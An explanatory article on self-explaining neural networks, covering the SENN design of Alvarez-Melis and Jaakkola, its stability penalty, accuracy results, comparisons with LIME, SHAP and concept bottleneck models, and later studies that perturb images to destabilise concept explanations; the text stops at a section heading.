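# Self-explaining neural networks: concept explanations for each input versus one set of rules for all inputs

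## What does it mean for a neural network to explain its own predictions?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a patient's record, into a prediction by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, often millions of them, and nobody can tell from those constants why the network classified one scanned digit as a 7 and another as a 2. A self-explaining neural network is designed to avoid this problem. It computes a few quantities that a person might recognise, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results to get its prediction. These quantities and weights also serve as the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed the best-known version, called SENN, in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They had in mind fields such as medicine and law, where people may never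 use a model that nobody can interpret.

### The linear model

The design grew out of the linear model, one of the plainest tools in statistics. Suppose a model estimates a flat's monthly rent in euros from two features, its floor area and the walk to the nearest station:

rent = 200 + 12 × (square metres) − 5 × (minutes' walk)

For a 50-square-metre flat ten minutes from the station, the model predicts 200 + 600 − 50 = 750 euros. The general form is f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ, where the x's are the features and the θ's are the weights.

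Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons for calling such a model interpretable. First, its features come from observation, as floor area does. Second, each weight has a sign and a size, so a tenant can see that every extra square metre adds 12 euros to the predicted rent and every extra minute of walking subtracts 5. Third, the model only adds the contributions together, so each can be read separately. For example, a ten-minute walk lowers the predicted rent by 50 euros whether the flat is large or small.

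All this holds only while the list of features is short. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that no user can follow hundreds or thousands of weights, even if all of them are visible. A more basic weakness of the linear model is that the world is often not linear. A long walk to the station may matter a great deal in the city centre and hardly at all in a suburb where everyone drives. A neural network can learn such a pattern, but it does not have one fixed weight for each feature.

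It does have something similar at each single input. Nudge one input number slightly, hold the others still, and note how fast the output moves. Do this for every input number and write down the rates: that list is the gradient. For the rent model the gradient is (12, −5) at every flat. For a neural network it differs from one input to the next, and ordinary training does nothing to make it change slowly. (Training itself runs on gradients, taken with respect to the network's constants instead of its inputs. The training program works out how the error would move with each constant and shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers the error.)

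### Explanations computed after training

One approach, called post-hoc explanation, leaves the network unchanged and explains its predictions afterwards. LIME, developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most influence to the copies nearest the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which credits each feature with the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. Both methods return a list of signed weights. In an illustration of LIME applied to a model that diagnoses flu, sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

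These methods work on any model, and they may be the only choice for a network that is already trained. Their weak point is faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation matches what the prediction depends on. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model. They aim instead for faithfulness near one input, and add that if the network is highly nonlinear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, object that a post-hoc explanation is never the basis on which the network made its prediction, so it can mislead. Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that explaining opaque models after the fact is likely to prolong bad practice in courts and hospitals,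 and that people should build models that are interpretable from the start. According to Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) in *Interpretability and Explainability*, she also objects that a list of feature weights often shows which parts of the input a model uses but not how it uses them.

The other complaint, that explanations are unstable, is easier to test. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) applied LIME and SHAP to two classifiers on the same artificial two-dimensional data. The explanations were steady for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network they varied considerably between some neighbouring points, and LIME and SHAP often disagreed with each other. When they added random noise to an image of a handwritten digit, the network's confidence in its answer barely changed, but the explanations did, in some cases dramatically. For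 a photograph of a dog, they searched for the small change that would most destabilise the explanation. The network predicted the same breed before and after, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the map of the pixels that mattered most looked remarkably different.

Later work by other researchers also found problems with the reliability of LIME and SHAP. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) tested LIME on text classifiers and got inconsistent results for the same model and text, especially when LIME drew few altered copies of the text. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scored the robustness of explanations of a neural network and left LIME and SHAP out of its main analysis because their scores fell below the threshold of 0.50. A third post-hoc method, DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through the network's layers, did much better on the same network, so these problems are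 not inherent to post-hoc explanation.

Whether explanations should be stable is also debatable, because if a network behaves erratically around some input, a faithful explanation should be erratic too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this question and answer that it depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer looking for a bug wants to see every influence on the output, including stray background pixels, whereas someone who wants to learn about the thing being modelled needs the influences that persist from one input to its neighbours. When the network is erratic, a post-hoc method cannot produce an explanation that is both stable and faithful. The alternative is to change the network so that it behaves steadily and a stable explanation can also be faithful.

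### Building the explanation into the model

Built-in explanation is based on the idea, which Lundberg and Lee mention in passing, that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Self-explaining networks are designed to keep as much of this property as possible in a model that is not simple, by computing each prediction from its explanation.

The SENN had two forerunners among neural networks. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained one network to pick a short piece of a text and a second network to predict from that piece alone. To predict how a reviewer rated a beer's look, for example, the model should pick out the words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" from the review. The contextual explanation networks of Al-Shedivat and colleagues use one part of the input, such as a satellite image of a district, to produce the weights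 of a small linear model. The linear model then predicts from survey answers whether a household is poor, and its weights can differ between a city and the countryside.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found limitations in both approaches. The text model shows which words the prediction rests on but not how the second network uses them, because that network is as opaque as any other. The contextual networks do show how the features combine, but nothing in their training explicitly forces the weights to stay stable, and the features are supplied in advance. Marcinkevičs and Vogt trace both the contextual networks and the SENN to an earlier idea from statistics, Hastie and Tibshirani's varying-coefficient model, which is a linear model whose weights shift smoothly with other variables.

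### Concepts, and two ways to get them

Ready-made features work well for a rent model or a household survey but poorly for images, because a single pixel means nothing to a person. People recognise a digit by its strokes. In this literature, a concept is a quantity that the network computes from the input and that should match something a person can recognise, such as how strongly a diagonal stroke is present. One SENN trained on handwritten digits had a concept that seemed to respond to diagonal strokes and another that responded largely to stylised 2s.

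That network learned its concepts without labeled strokes, using an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses the input into a few numbers, such as five for a digit image of 784 pixels. The decoder reconstructs the image from only those five numbers. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which measures how far the reconstructed image is from the original, for instance as the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. The error can be low only if the five numbers capture whatever distinguishes one image from another, which may not be what a person would notice.

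The other way is to pay people to label the concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks, which they called concept bottleneck models, to predict concepts that people had chosen and labelled in the training data, and then to predict the answer from those concepts alone. Their bird classifier sorts photographs into 200 species using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The best version misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, the bottleneck model was no less accurate than an ordinary network.

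A user can also correct the concepts that a concept bottleneck model predicts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the x-ray, she can change that one value and the model will update its prediction. But training the model requires examples labelled with each concept, and even paid labelling can be inaccurate. The bird labels were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species. If most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label, whatever its photograph showed.

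### One input or every input

Suppose a classifier only has to tell handwritten 7s from 2s and uses three concepts: a diagonal stroke, a bar along the bottom, and a short crossbar through the middle, which many Europeans add to a 7. Its explanation for one image might be as follows.

| Concept | Value in this image | Weight for "7" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | +3 | +2.7 |
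| Bottom bar | 0.1 | −4 | −0.4 |
| Crossbar | 0.0 | +2 | 0.0 |

The contributions add up to 2.3, which is above zero, so the answer is 7. This is a local explanation, which means it accounts for the prediction on that image and perhaps on very similar ones. A SENN gives explanations of this kind. It computes the weights (its "relevance scores") afresh for each input, so they may well differ for the next image.

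A global explanation describes how the model decides on every possible input. For the same task it could be a rule set, a list of if-then rules over the concepts:

- IF diagonal stroke AND NOT bottom bar, THEN 7
- IF crossbar, THEN 7

The classifier outputs 7 when at least one of these rules holds, and 2 otherwise. A network can learn such rules from data. A reader can find faults in the rules without looking at any images. For example, the classifier will always label a 2 with a stray pen mark through its middle as a 7. A reader couldn't learn this from the table, which shows only that the crossbar had a weight of +2 for one image without a crossbar, not what the weight would be for an image with one.

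Reading more tables helps only to a limited extent. Ribeiro and colleagues propose showing users a well-chosen selection of local explanations to give them a sense of the whole model, but they also warn that features that matter globally may not matter for a given input, and vice versa. The rent formula avoids this difficulty because its two weights explain the rent of one flat and the rent of all flats equally well. A model loses this property once its weights depend on the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept this loss deliberately. They want a model that acts as a simple one locally "but not globally", because a model that was simple everywhere could not learn much of what a neural network can.

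### Where the SENN belongs

By 2025 there were enough self-explaining designs to fill a long survey. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, sort them into five families by the form the explanation takes:

- Attribution: the network computes how much each feature contributes to the output.
- Function: the network consists of visible mathematical functions, or learns an equation outright.
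- Concept: the network predicts recognisable concepts and then the answer from them, as concept bottleneck models do.
- Prototype: the network compares the input with typical cases that it learned in training.
- Rule: the network contains logical rules, either given in advance or learned.

Ji and colleagues place the SENN in the attribution family, as a pioneer, even though it uses concepts. This is reasonable because the weights are essential to the design, while the concepts are optional. In their experiments on tabular data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the raw features in place of concepts. Some networks also combine families by computing concepts first and then learning logical rules over them.

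Ji and colleagues note in their survey that an attribution model can share one set of weights across all inputs, but it then typically becomes an ordinary linear model. A single explanation that covers every input of a nonlinear classifier therefore has to come from outside the SENN's branch of the attribution family, for example from a rule set.

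## How does a self-explaining neural network produce a prediction and its explanation?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola build the SENN by generalising the linear model in three steps. Each step makes the model more flexible but may make it less readable.

### From fixed weights to the general formula

The first step is to let the weights of a linear model depend on the input. The model f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ becomes f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ, where a neural network computes the weights for each x. Both formulas omit the constant term θ₀. For example, a model that predicts rent could subtract 8 euros for each minute's walk to the station if the home is in the city centre, but only 1 euro if it is in a suburb.

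The model is now nearly as powerful as any neural network, but its weights have lost their meaning. The original weights give a rent of 750 euros for the 50-square-metre flat ten minutes from the station. A weight of 15 on floor area and 0 on the walk, with no constant, also gives 750, but a tenant who read those weights would conclude that the walk is irrelevant. The linear model can't use these weights because they don't fit the other flats, whereas this model can give each flat its own weights. On their conference poster, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe the model at this stage as "not really more interpretable (so far)". They add a stability penalty, which pushes the model to behave around each input like a linear model with steady weights.

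The second step replaces the raw features with concepts, h₁(x) to hₖ(x), so that f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x). An expert might design the concepts. For example, doctors who look for tumours in medical images already judge how rugged, irregular or elongated the tissue is. A concept can also be the total of a group of pixels or the distance between the input and a typical example. A network can also learn the concepts. Setting h(x) = x brings back the raw features. The relevance scores now have to stay steady between inputs with similar concept values, instead of between inputs with similar pixels.

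The third step replaces the sum with a more general function g, called the aggregator:

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call a model of this form self-explaining if it meets five conditions:

- P1: The aggregator handles each product θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) separately and then adds up the results, so no term mixes two products. It is also monotone, meaning that it never switches between rising and falling as a product grows.
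- P2: Raising any product never lowers the output.
- P3: The relevance scores are locally stable. Around every input there is a neighbourhood in which the scores change by at most L times as much as the concept values do. The constant L can differ from one input to another.
- P4: Each concept is an interpretable representation of the input.
- P5: The number of concepts, k, is small.

Such a model explains a prediction with a list of concept values and their relevance scores. The definition also covers some much older methods, such as the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the class of the most similar training example.

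A plain sum satisfies P1 and P2 automatically, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used one in all their experiments. The network must be trained to satisfy P3. There is no general test for P4 and P5, because the right concepts, and the right number of them, depend on the task.

The sum also guarantees less than it did in the rent model. The products are still separate terms, but each relevance score depends on the whole input, so concepts can interact inside the scores. For example, a crossbar might have a score of +2 for "7" when the image has no bottom bar and −3 when it has one. Ji and colleagues make the general point that a separate structure for contributions does not make them meaningful, because without explicit constraints their values can depend on feature interactions or spurious correlations.

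### The three networks

A SENN that learns its own concepts contains three neural networks. The concept encoder turns the input into k concept values, and the relevance network computes the relevance scores from the same input. The decoder reconstructs the input and is needed only for training. The aggregator only performs addition, so it has no parameters to learn. Because every step is differentiable, all three networks can be trained together.

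Most of the capacity goes into the relevance network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted the model to stay powerful even when the concepts are just the raw features, and in that case the relevance network has to hold everything the model learns. The two networks differed greatly in size in their model for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The concept encoder had two convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors over the image, with 10 and 20 detectors. The relevance network had five such layers with between 64 and 512 detectors each, followed by further layers. For handwritten digits, the two networks were much closer in size, with the same convolutional layers but ten times as many outputs in the relevance network.

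The relevance network gives each concept a separate score for each class. A diagonal stroke, for example, may count for "7" and against "0". With five concepts and ten digits, the network produces 50 scores for every image. The five concept values are the same for all classes. The model uses these values and the scores to compute one total per class, then predicts the class with the highest total.

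### A worked example

Suppose a SENN with three concepts must classify an image as a 7 or a 9. The concept encoder detects a strong diagonal stroke (0.9), a faint closed loop (0.2) and hardly any crossbar (0.1). The relevance network produces two scores for each concept, one for 7 and one for 9, and the model multiplies each score by the concept's value.

| Concept | Value h | Score θ for "7" | Contribution to "7" | Score θ for "9" | Contribution to "9" |
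|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Closed loop | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Crossbar | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| Total | | | 1.65 | | 0.65 |

The model turns the totals into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each total and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Between these two classes, "7" gets a probability of e^1.65 / (e^1.65 + e^0.65), or about 0.73.

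The user sees the prediction, "7", and a bar for each concept. The bar is long and positive for the diagonal stroke, short and negative for the loop, and close to zero for the crossbar. Pictures beside each bar show what the concept is.

The bars should show the products, θ times h, because the model adds up the products. The scores alone can mislead. In the column for "9", the loop has the highest score, 1.5, but the diagonal stroke contributes more to the total because the image contains a lot of diagonal stroke and very little loop. The sign of a score can also mislead. Hussain, Hoenes, Bardarov and a fellow student, who rebuilt the SENN from scratch, point out in their review *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* that a learned concept can take a negative value, in which case a positive score counts against the class.

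The relevance scores are still useful alongside the products. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, 2025) reports both for a SENN that decides which base stations a mobile device should connect to, and calls the products "effect scores". A concept with a high relevance score and an effect score near zero matters to the model but is nearly absent from this input.

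Bars for the predicted class alone do not explain why the model predicted it rather than another class. To explain this, Nowosadko and colleagues compute each concept's "sway score", which is its contribution to the predicted class minus its highest contribution to any other class. In the digit example, the sway scores are 1.35 for the diagonal stroke, −0.50 for the loop and 0.15 for the crossbar. They add up to 1.00, the gap between the two classes' totals. With more than two classes, they generally don't add up to the gap between the top two totals, because different concepts may contribute most to different competing classes.

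### How users find out what a concept is

The example gave its concepts names, but a learned concept has only a number, such as "Concept 3". To help users work out what a concept means, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola run the concept encoder on a sample of the data and show a grid of the few images with the highest value for that concept. If the images all contain a diagonal stroke, a user can conclude that the concept probably measures diagonal strokes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also suggest two other displays but did not try them: an artificial image built to raise the value of one concept and no others, and a picture of the patterns that the encoder's filters detect.

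The published explanation for handwritten digits covers two images and five concepts. Concept 3, which seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, contributed strongly to the correct answer for both images, each of which contained such a stroke. Concept 4, which seemed to respond to stylised 2s, also mattered for the second image but counted against the prediction for the first. The figure shows these contributions as bars, next to heat maps of influential pixels from post-hoc methods such as LIME. The heat maps are more detailed, while the SENN's explanation is shorter and can refer to whole shapes.

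How much a user learns from the explanation depends on reading the grids correctly. Hussain and colleagues read one grid differently, taking Concept 3 to be a horizontal dash together with a diagonal stroke, and said that such explanations "require some imagination". They also objected that the choice of images is arbitrary. A grid of the images with the lowest values could suggest another meaning for the same concept.

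On CIFAR-10 the grids showed mainly colours and simple patterns, such as stripes. These were enough to suggest why the SENN classified one deer as a ship. According to the explanation, the blue background counted against "deer". A user who saw this might check whether the model relies on backgrounds in general.

### Accuracy

A built-in explanation is of little use if the model predicts badly. In 2018 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested their SENN's accuracy on small tasks. One used the COMPAS data, which describe criminal defendants and include the scores a company's secret algorithm gave their risk of reoffending. The SENN, with raw features as its concepts, matched the risk label in 82.02% of test cases, against 78.54% for logistic regression, a linear model for classification. The difference suggests that input-dependent weights helped, but it doesn't show how the SENN compares with an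 ordinary neural network. On CIFAR-10 the SENN's accuracy was 78.56%, which they considered on par with ordinary models of that size.

All three reviewers for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, wanted better evidence on accuracy or tests on harder tasks. Hussain and colleagues later obtained similar accuracies on COMPAS and on the handwritten digits, but judged both tasks too simple to show that a SENN can match the best opaque models.

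*A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) reports a harder test of the SENN, using a larger, standard image network, ResNet18, as its concept encoder. The SENN reached 84.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 58.55% on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The paper's own model, which has no relevance network, reached 91.68% and 65.09% and used about 60% of the SENN's memory and training time.

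The comparison is imperfect, however, because only the SENN computes its prediction from its concepts, as it was designed to do. In Sarkar and colleagues' model, an ordinary classifier makes the prediction, and a second branch, trained to agree with the classifier, supplies the concepts. The result does show that the SENN's design reduced accuracy at that time.

The SENN still does well when it has only a few inputs and they are already meaningful. Nowosadko and colleagues tested theirs in a simulation with three devices and three base stations. It used 13 measurements, such as signal strength, directly as concepts. Its average reward over 15 test runs was 1.805, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary network and 1.428 for the best conventional rule of thumb.

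For larger tasks, researchers have kept the sum of concept contributions but changed how the model computes it. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built image classifiers that need no separate relevance network. Each layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, and adds no constant. For any one image, the layers after the concepts therefore reduce to a single multiplication, which gives each concept's exact contribution to every class. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the total for "school bus". The same calculation traces each concept back to the pixels, which the SENN's formula does not do. The classifiers remained competitive on ImageNet.

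Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied the additive idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion adjustable constants. Just before the output, a concept layer splits the score of each candidate word or word fragment exactly into contributions from concepts and a remainder that the concepts do not cover. The SENN has no such remainder, because every part of its total belongs to some concept. Steerling-8B also lacks the short list of concepts that P5 requires, since its designers labelled the training text with a library of over 33,000. On average, the model came within about 10% of the benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

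### The training loss

A SENN with learned concepts trains on a loss with three terms:

L_y(f(x), y) + λ L_θ(f) + ξ L_h(x, x̂)

Here y is the correct class and x̂ is the decoder's rebuilt version of the input x.

The first term is the classification loss, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. In the worked example, this loss would be 0.31 if the image showed a 7 and 1.31 if it showed a 9. The second term is the stability penalty. The third is the reconstruction penalty, which in practice comes with a further penalty that keeps most concepts inactive for any one input. The designer chooses λ and ξ, which set how much the second and third terms count relative to the first. When the concepts are the raw features, there is nothing to reconstruct, so the third term is omitted.

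The two penalties are necessary because the formula alone does not guarantee a useful explanation, since either the relevance network or the concept encoder could compute the whole prediction. A NIPS reviewer objected that computing the scores with a neural network "just moves the uninterpretability". For example, if the first concept is 1 for every image and the others are always 0, the relevance network can use the ten class totals of any opaque digit classifier as the first concept's scores. The model still has the required form and its sum is exact, but its explanation for every image classified as a 7 is that Concept 1, which is present in every image, counted towards "7". The stability penalty discourages this solution because the scores change between images while the concepts stay the same.

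The same reviewer doubted that learned concepts would be any more interpretable than the raw input. In the reverse extreme case, the concept encoder could compute ten concepts, each equal to the opaque classifier's total for one digit. The relevance network would then give each concept a score of 1 for its own digit and 0 for the rest. These scores never change, so the stability penalty is zero, and the explanation for a 7 is that the image looks like a 7. Concept 4 in the published example, with its grid of stylised 2s, is already close to a detector for a single class. The reconstruction penalty has to discourage this solution, since a concept that only tells 2s from other digits is little help in redrawing the slant and thickness of a particular 2.

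## What stops the explanation from changing between similar inputs?

The SENN's formula alone does nothing to keep explanations steady, because the relevance scores can hide a whole opaque classifier even when the concepts are informative. Take any function F, such as the total that an opaque network computes for "7", and any concept encoder h whose values are never all zero. Let the relevance scores be

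θ(x) = F(x) h(x) / ‖h(x)‖²

where ‖h(x)‖² is the sum of the squared concept values. Multiplying each score by its concept value and adding up the products gives F(x)‖h(x)‖² / ‖h(x)‖², which is just F(x). The result has the form of a SENN and makes exactly the opaque network's predictions.

Its explanations can look sensible. Suppose the concept values are those from the worked example (diagonal stroke 0.9, closed loop 0.2, crossbar 0.1) and the opaque network's total for "7" is also 1.65. The squared values add up to 0.86, so the scores are 1.73, 0.38 and 0.19, and the contributions are 1.55, 0.08 and 0.02. The diagonal stroke gets 94% of the total, but only because it has the largest value. It would get the same share for "9" or any other class, whatever F computes, so the explanation contains no information about how F reached its answer.

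To rule out such models, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola restrict how the scores can change from one input to the next.

### Locally difference-bounded scores

The restriction is condition P3. In symbols, the scores θ are locally difference bounded by the concepts h if, for every input x₀, there are a distance δ > 0 and a constant L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < δ

This resembles Lipschitz continuity, the standard mathematical limit on how steep a function can be, except that it compares the change in the scores with the change in the concepts rather than the change in the pixels. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also considered requiring one L for all inputs but decided against it because real data often lie on irregular shapes within the input space, where a uniform limit might be too strict.

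When there are fewer concepts than input numbers, the definition means that the prediction can't respond, close to x₀, to anything the concepts don't capture. An image close to x₀ with the same concept values must also have the same scores, and therefore the same prediction. The scores built from F violate the definition if F responds to anything the concepts don't capture there.

The definition is much easier to satisfy when the concepts are raw features. L can be as large as necessary, so any scores that change without jumps or infinitely steep slopes satisfy it. If F is an ordinary neural network, the scores built from F also satisfy it, except at the all-zero input. The size of L is therefore what matters, and training has to reduce it.

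### The stability penalty

Checking the definition would mean comparing each input with all its neighbours, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a quantity that the training program can compute at a single input instead.

Imagine first that the scores were constants. A nudge to the input would then change the output only by changing the concepts. By the chain rule, the gradient of f would be θᵀJ_h, where J_h (the Jacobian of h) is the table of rates at which each concept value changes with each input number. If the scores change as well, the actual gradient ∇f will generally differ from this. The stability penalty is the size of the difference:

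L_θ(f) = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

When the concepts are the raw features, θᵀJ_h is θ. The penalty is then zero if each feature's score equals the rate at which the output changes with that feature, which is how a reader would naturally understand a weight.

The product rule shows what the penalty measures in general. Since f is the sum of the products θᵢhᵢ, its gradient has two parts:

∇f = Σ θᵢ∇hᵢ + Σ hᵢ∇θᵢ

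The first sum is θᵀJ_h. Subtracting it leaves

L_θ(f) = ‖Σ hᵢ∇θᵢ‖ = ‖J_θᵀh‖

where J_θ is the Jacobian of the scores. The penalty is therefore the part of the gradient that comes from changing scores.

For example, suppose the diagonal stroke has a value of 0.9 and a score of 2.0 for "7". Brightening one pixel raises the value at a rate of 0.1 and the score at a rate of 0.5. The stroke's contribution then grows at a rate of 2.0 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65. A user who treated the score as a fixed weight would expect a rate of only 0.20. The penalty applies to the remaining 0.45.

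The penalty also discourages the scores built from F. It is zero for those scores only where F rises and falls in exact proportion to ‖h(x)‖, which hardly any useful classifier does.

### Unstable scores with no penalty

A low penalty doesn't guarantee stable scores. One reason is that the formula multiplies each ∇θᵢ by hᵢ. If a concept is absent from an image, so that hᵢ is zero, its score can change at any speed without adding to the penalty. A user therefore can't rely on that score to learn how a crossbar would count if the image had one.

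Changes in several scores can also cancel out. For example, suppose a model has two raw features and outputs the larger of them, f(x) = max(x₁, x₂). A small ReLU network, whose units pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, can compute this function. If such a network adds no constants (bias terms), it divides the input space into regions, and within each region its output is a weighted sum of the inputs with fixed weights. The output then equals the gradient times the input, so the gradient can serve as the relevance scores. The penalty is zero everywhere except on the boundaries between regions, where the gradient may not exist.

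In this example the scores are (1, 0) where x₁ is larger and (0, 1) where x₂ is larger. The output is 0.51 for both (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), but all the credit moves from the first feature to the second. The penalty is zero at both inputs, even though the change in the scores is 50 times the change in the features. For (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501), it is 500 times. The ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach the boundary from opposite sides, so no constant L can satisfy the definition there, and in this respect the penalty is weaker than the definition it replaces.

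A relevance network made of ordinary layers can't produce a true jump, but its output can change very steeply within a narrow strip of inputs. Training computes the penalty only at the training examples, and there may be none in the strip.

### The stability tests of 2018

Since a low penalty proves little, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested the stability of trained models directly. For a given input x, they searched its neighbourhood for the input x′ with the largest ratio

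‖explanation(x) − explanation(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

For a SENN, the explanation was the list of relevance scores. For methods that explain raw inputs, the change in the explanation was divided by the change in the input itself. The SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than LIME, SHAP, four gradient-based methods, and a method that hides parts of the input and records how the output changes.

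The search for the worst cases was more thorough for the SENN than for the other methods. The SENN is differentiable from end to end, so its gradients could guide the search. The other methods got a trial-and-error search, limited to 40 evaluations for LIME and 200 for the rest. A weaker search tends to miss the worst cases, which should have made the other methods look more stable than they were, but the SENN still did better.

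A bigger problem is that the ratio depends on the units. Multiplying all of a SENN's concept values by 10 and dividing all its scores by 10 leaves every contribution and prediction unchanged, but reduces the ratio by a factor of 100. Comparisons between methods whose scores have different units are therefore hard to interpret. Comparing SENNs that use the same raw features and differ only in the strength of the penalty is safer.

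On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared explanations for two people whose records differed only in whether they were African American. The SENN trained with the penalty gave more consistent explanations of the two risk predictions than the one trained without it. They also compared explanations for slightly altered copies of a handwritten digit. Without the penalty, the SENN's explanations varied greatly and sometimes contradicted each other. A fairly weak penalty, with λ = 0.0002, made them steadier.

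Researchers still use the worst-case ratio. *There is More to Attention* (2025), a study of explanations for image models, lists it beside a newer measure by Xu-Darme and colleagues. The newer measure penalises changes in an explanation only when the model's behaviour stays the same. This accounts for the objection that a faithful explanation of an erratic model should be erratic too.

### The cost in accuracy

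A stronger penalty leaves the relevance network less freedom, which may make the predictions worse. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting they tried, λ = 1. That is about 130 errors instead of 89 on the 10,000 test images. The model behind their published digit explanations reached 99.03%. On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, they also saw a trade-off between stability and accuracy, but the penalty often improved accuracy. They suggest that it acted as a general restraint, which can keep a network from fitting quirks of its training data.

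The students who rebuilt the SENN report in their review, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, that accuracy fell as they strengthened the penalty. They expected a drop, but it was significantly larger than in the original paper. They had written their own code because the public version seemed to contain a major bug. They did not conclude that the original results were wrong, since many details of an experiment can affect its outcome, and they called for more experiments.

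Nowosadko and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained SENNs to assign mobile devices to base stations. The average reward fell roughly linearly as λ rose. They used λ = 0.001 for their main comparison, in which the SENN matched an ordinary network. We therefore can't assume the small loss on MNIST is typical, because digits are easy to classify and a model can be heavily constrained before it starts making mistakes.

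### Changing the concepts instead of the scores

An explanation consists of concept values and scores, but the penalty applies only to the scores. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) tested whether the concept values were also stable. They used Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's code to train a SENN with 12 concepts on handwritten digits. For each test image, they looked for a slight change that kept the model's predicted class the same but brought the concept values as close as possible to those of a different digit.

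The main example is an image of a 9, altered so that its concept values resembled those of a 2. The altered image still looked much like the original to a person, and the model still classified it as a 9. But a user who read the concept values would have seen an explanation suited to a 2.

To see how common this was, Zheng and colleagues compared distances between concept values across the whole test set. Normally, an image's concept values are much closer to those of the nearest image of the same digit than to those of the nearest image of another digit. But the altered images' values were typically closer to those of some image of another digit than an unaltered image's values are to those of the nearest image of the same digit.

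The relevance scores, meanwhile, generally stayed the same. This surprised Zheng and colleagues, who had expected the relevance network to respond to the altered 9 as if it were a 2. The prediction stayed the same because, with the relevance scores for a 9, even concept values like those of a 2 gave "9" the highest total. This suggests that the relevance network was recognising the digit largely by itself, and that the concept values had little influence on the answer.

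Zheng and colleagues tested only one simple image dataset. They deliberately searched for the alterations, so random noise might do less harm. They also allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, which is nearly a third of the range from black to white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had set out to measure worst-case stability, and the concept values were not stable by that standard.

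The stability penalty can't stop the explanation from changing through its concepts. In ∇f − θᵀJ_h, the term containing the Jacobian of the concepts, J_h, cancels out, leaving Σ hᵢ∇θᵢ, which includes the scores' rates of change but not the concepts'. If the scores stay constant, the penalty is zero however fast the concepts change. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this with a second self-explaining model, a prototype network. Its constant weights make its worst-case ratio zero, but they could still change its explanations.

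The worst-case ratio divides by the change in the concept values, so a larger change makes the ratio smaller. By this measure, the altered 9 counts as very stable because its scores did not change, even though its concepts changed a lot.

### Unstable concepts in other models

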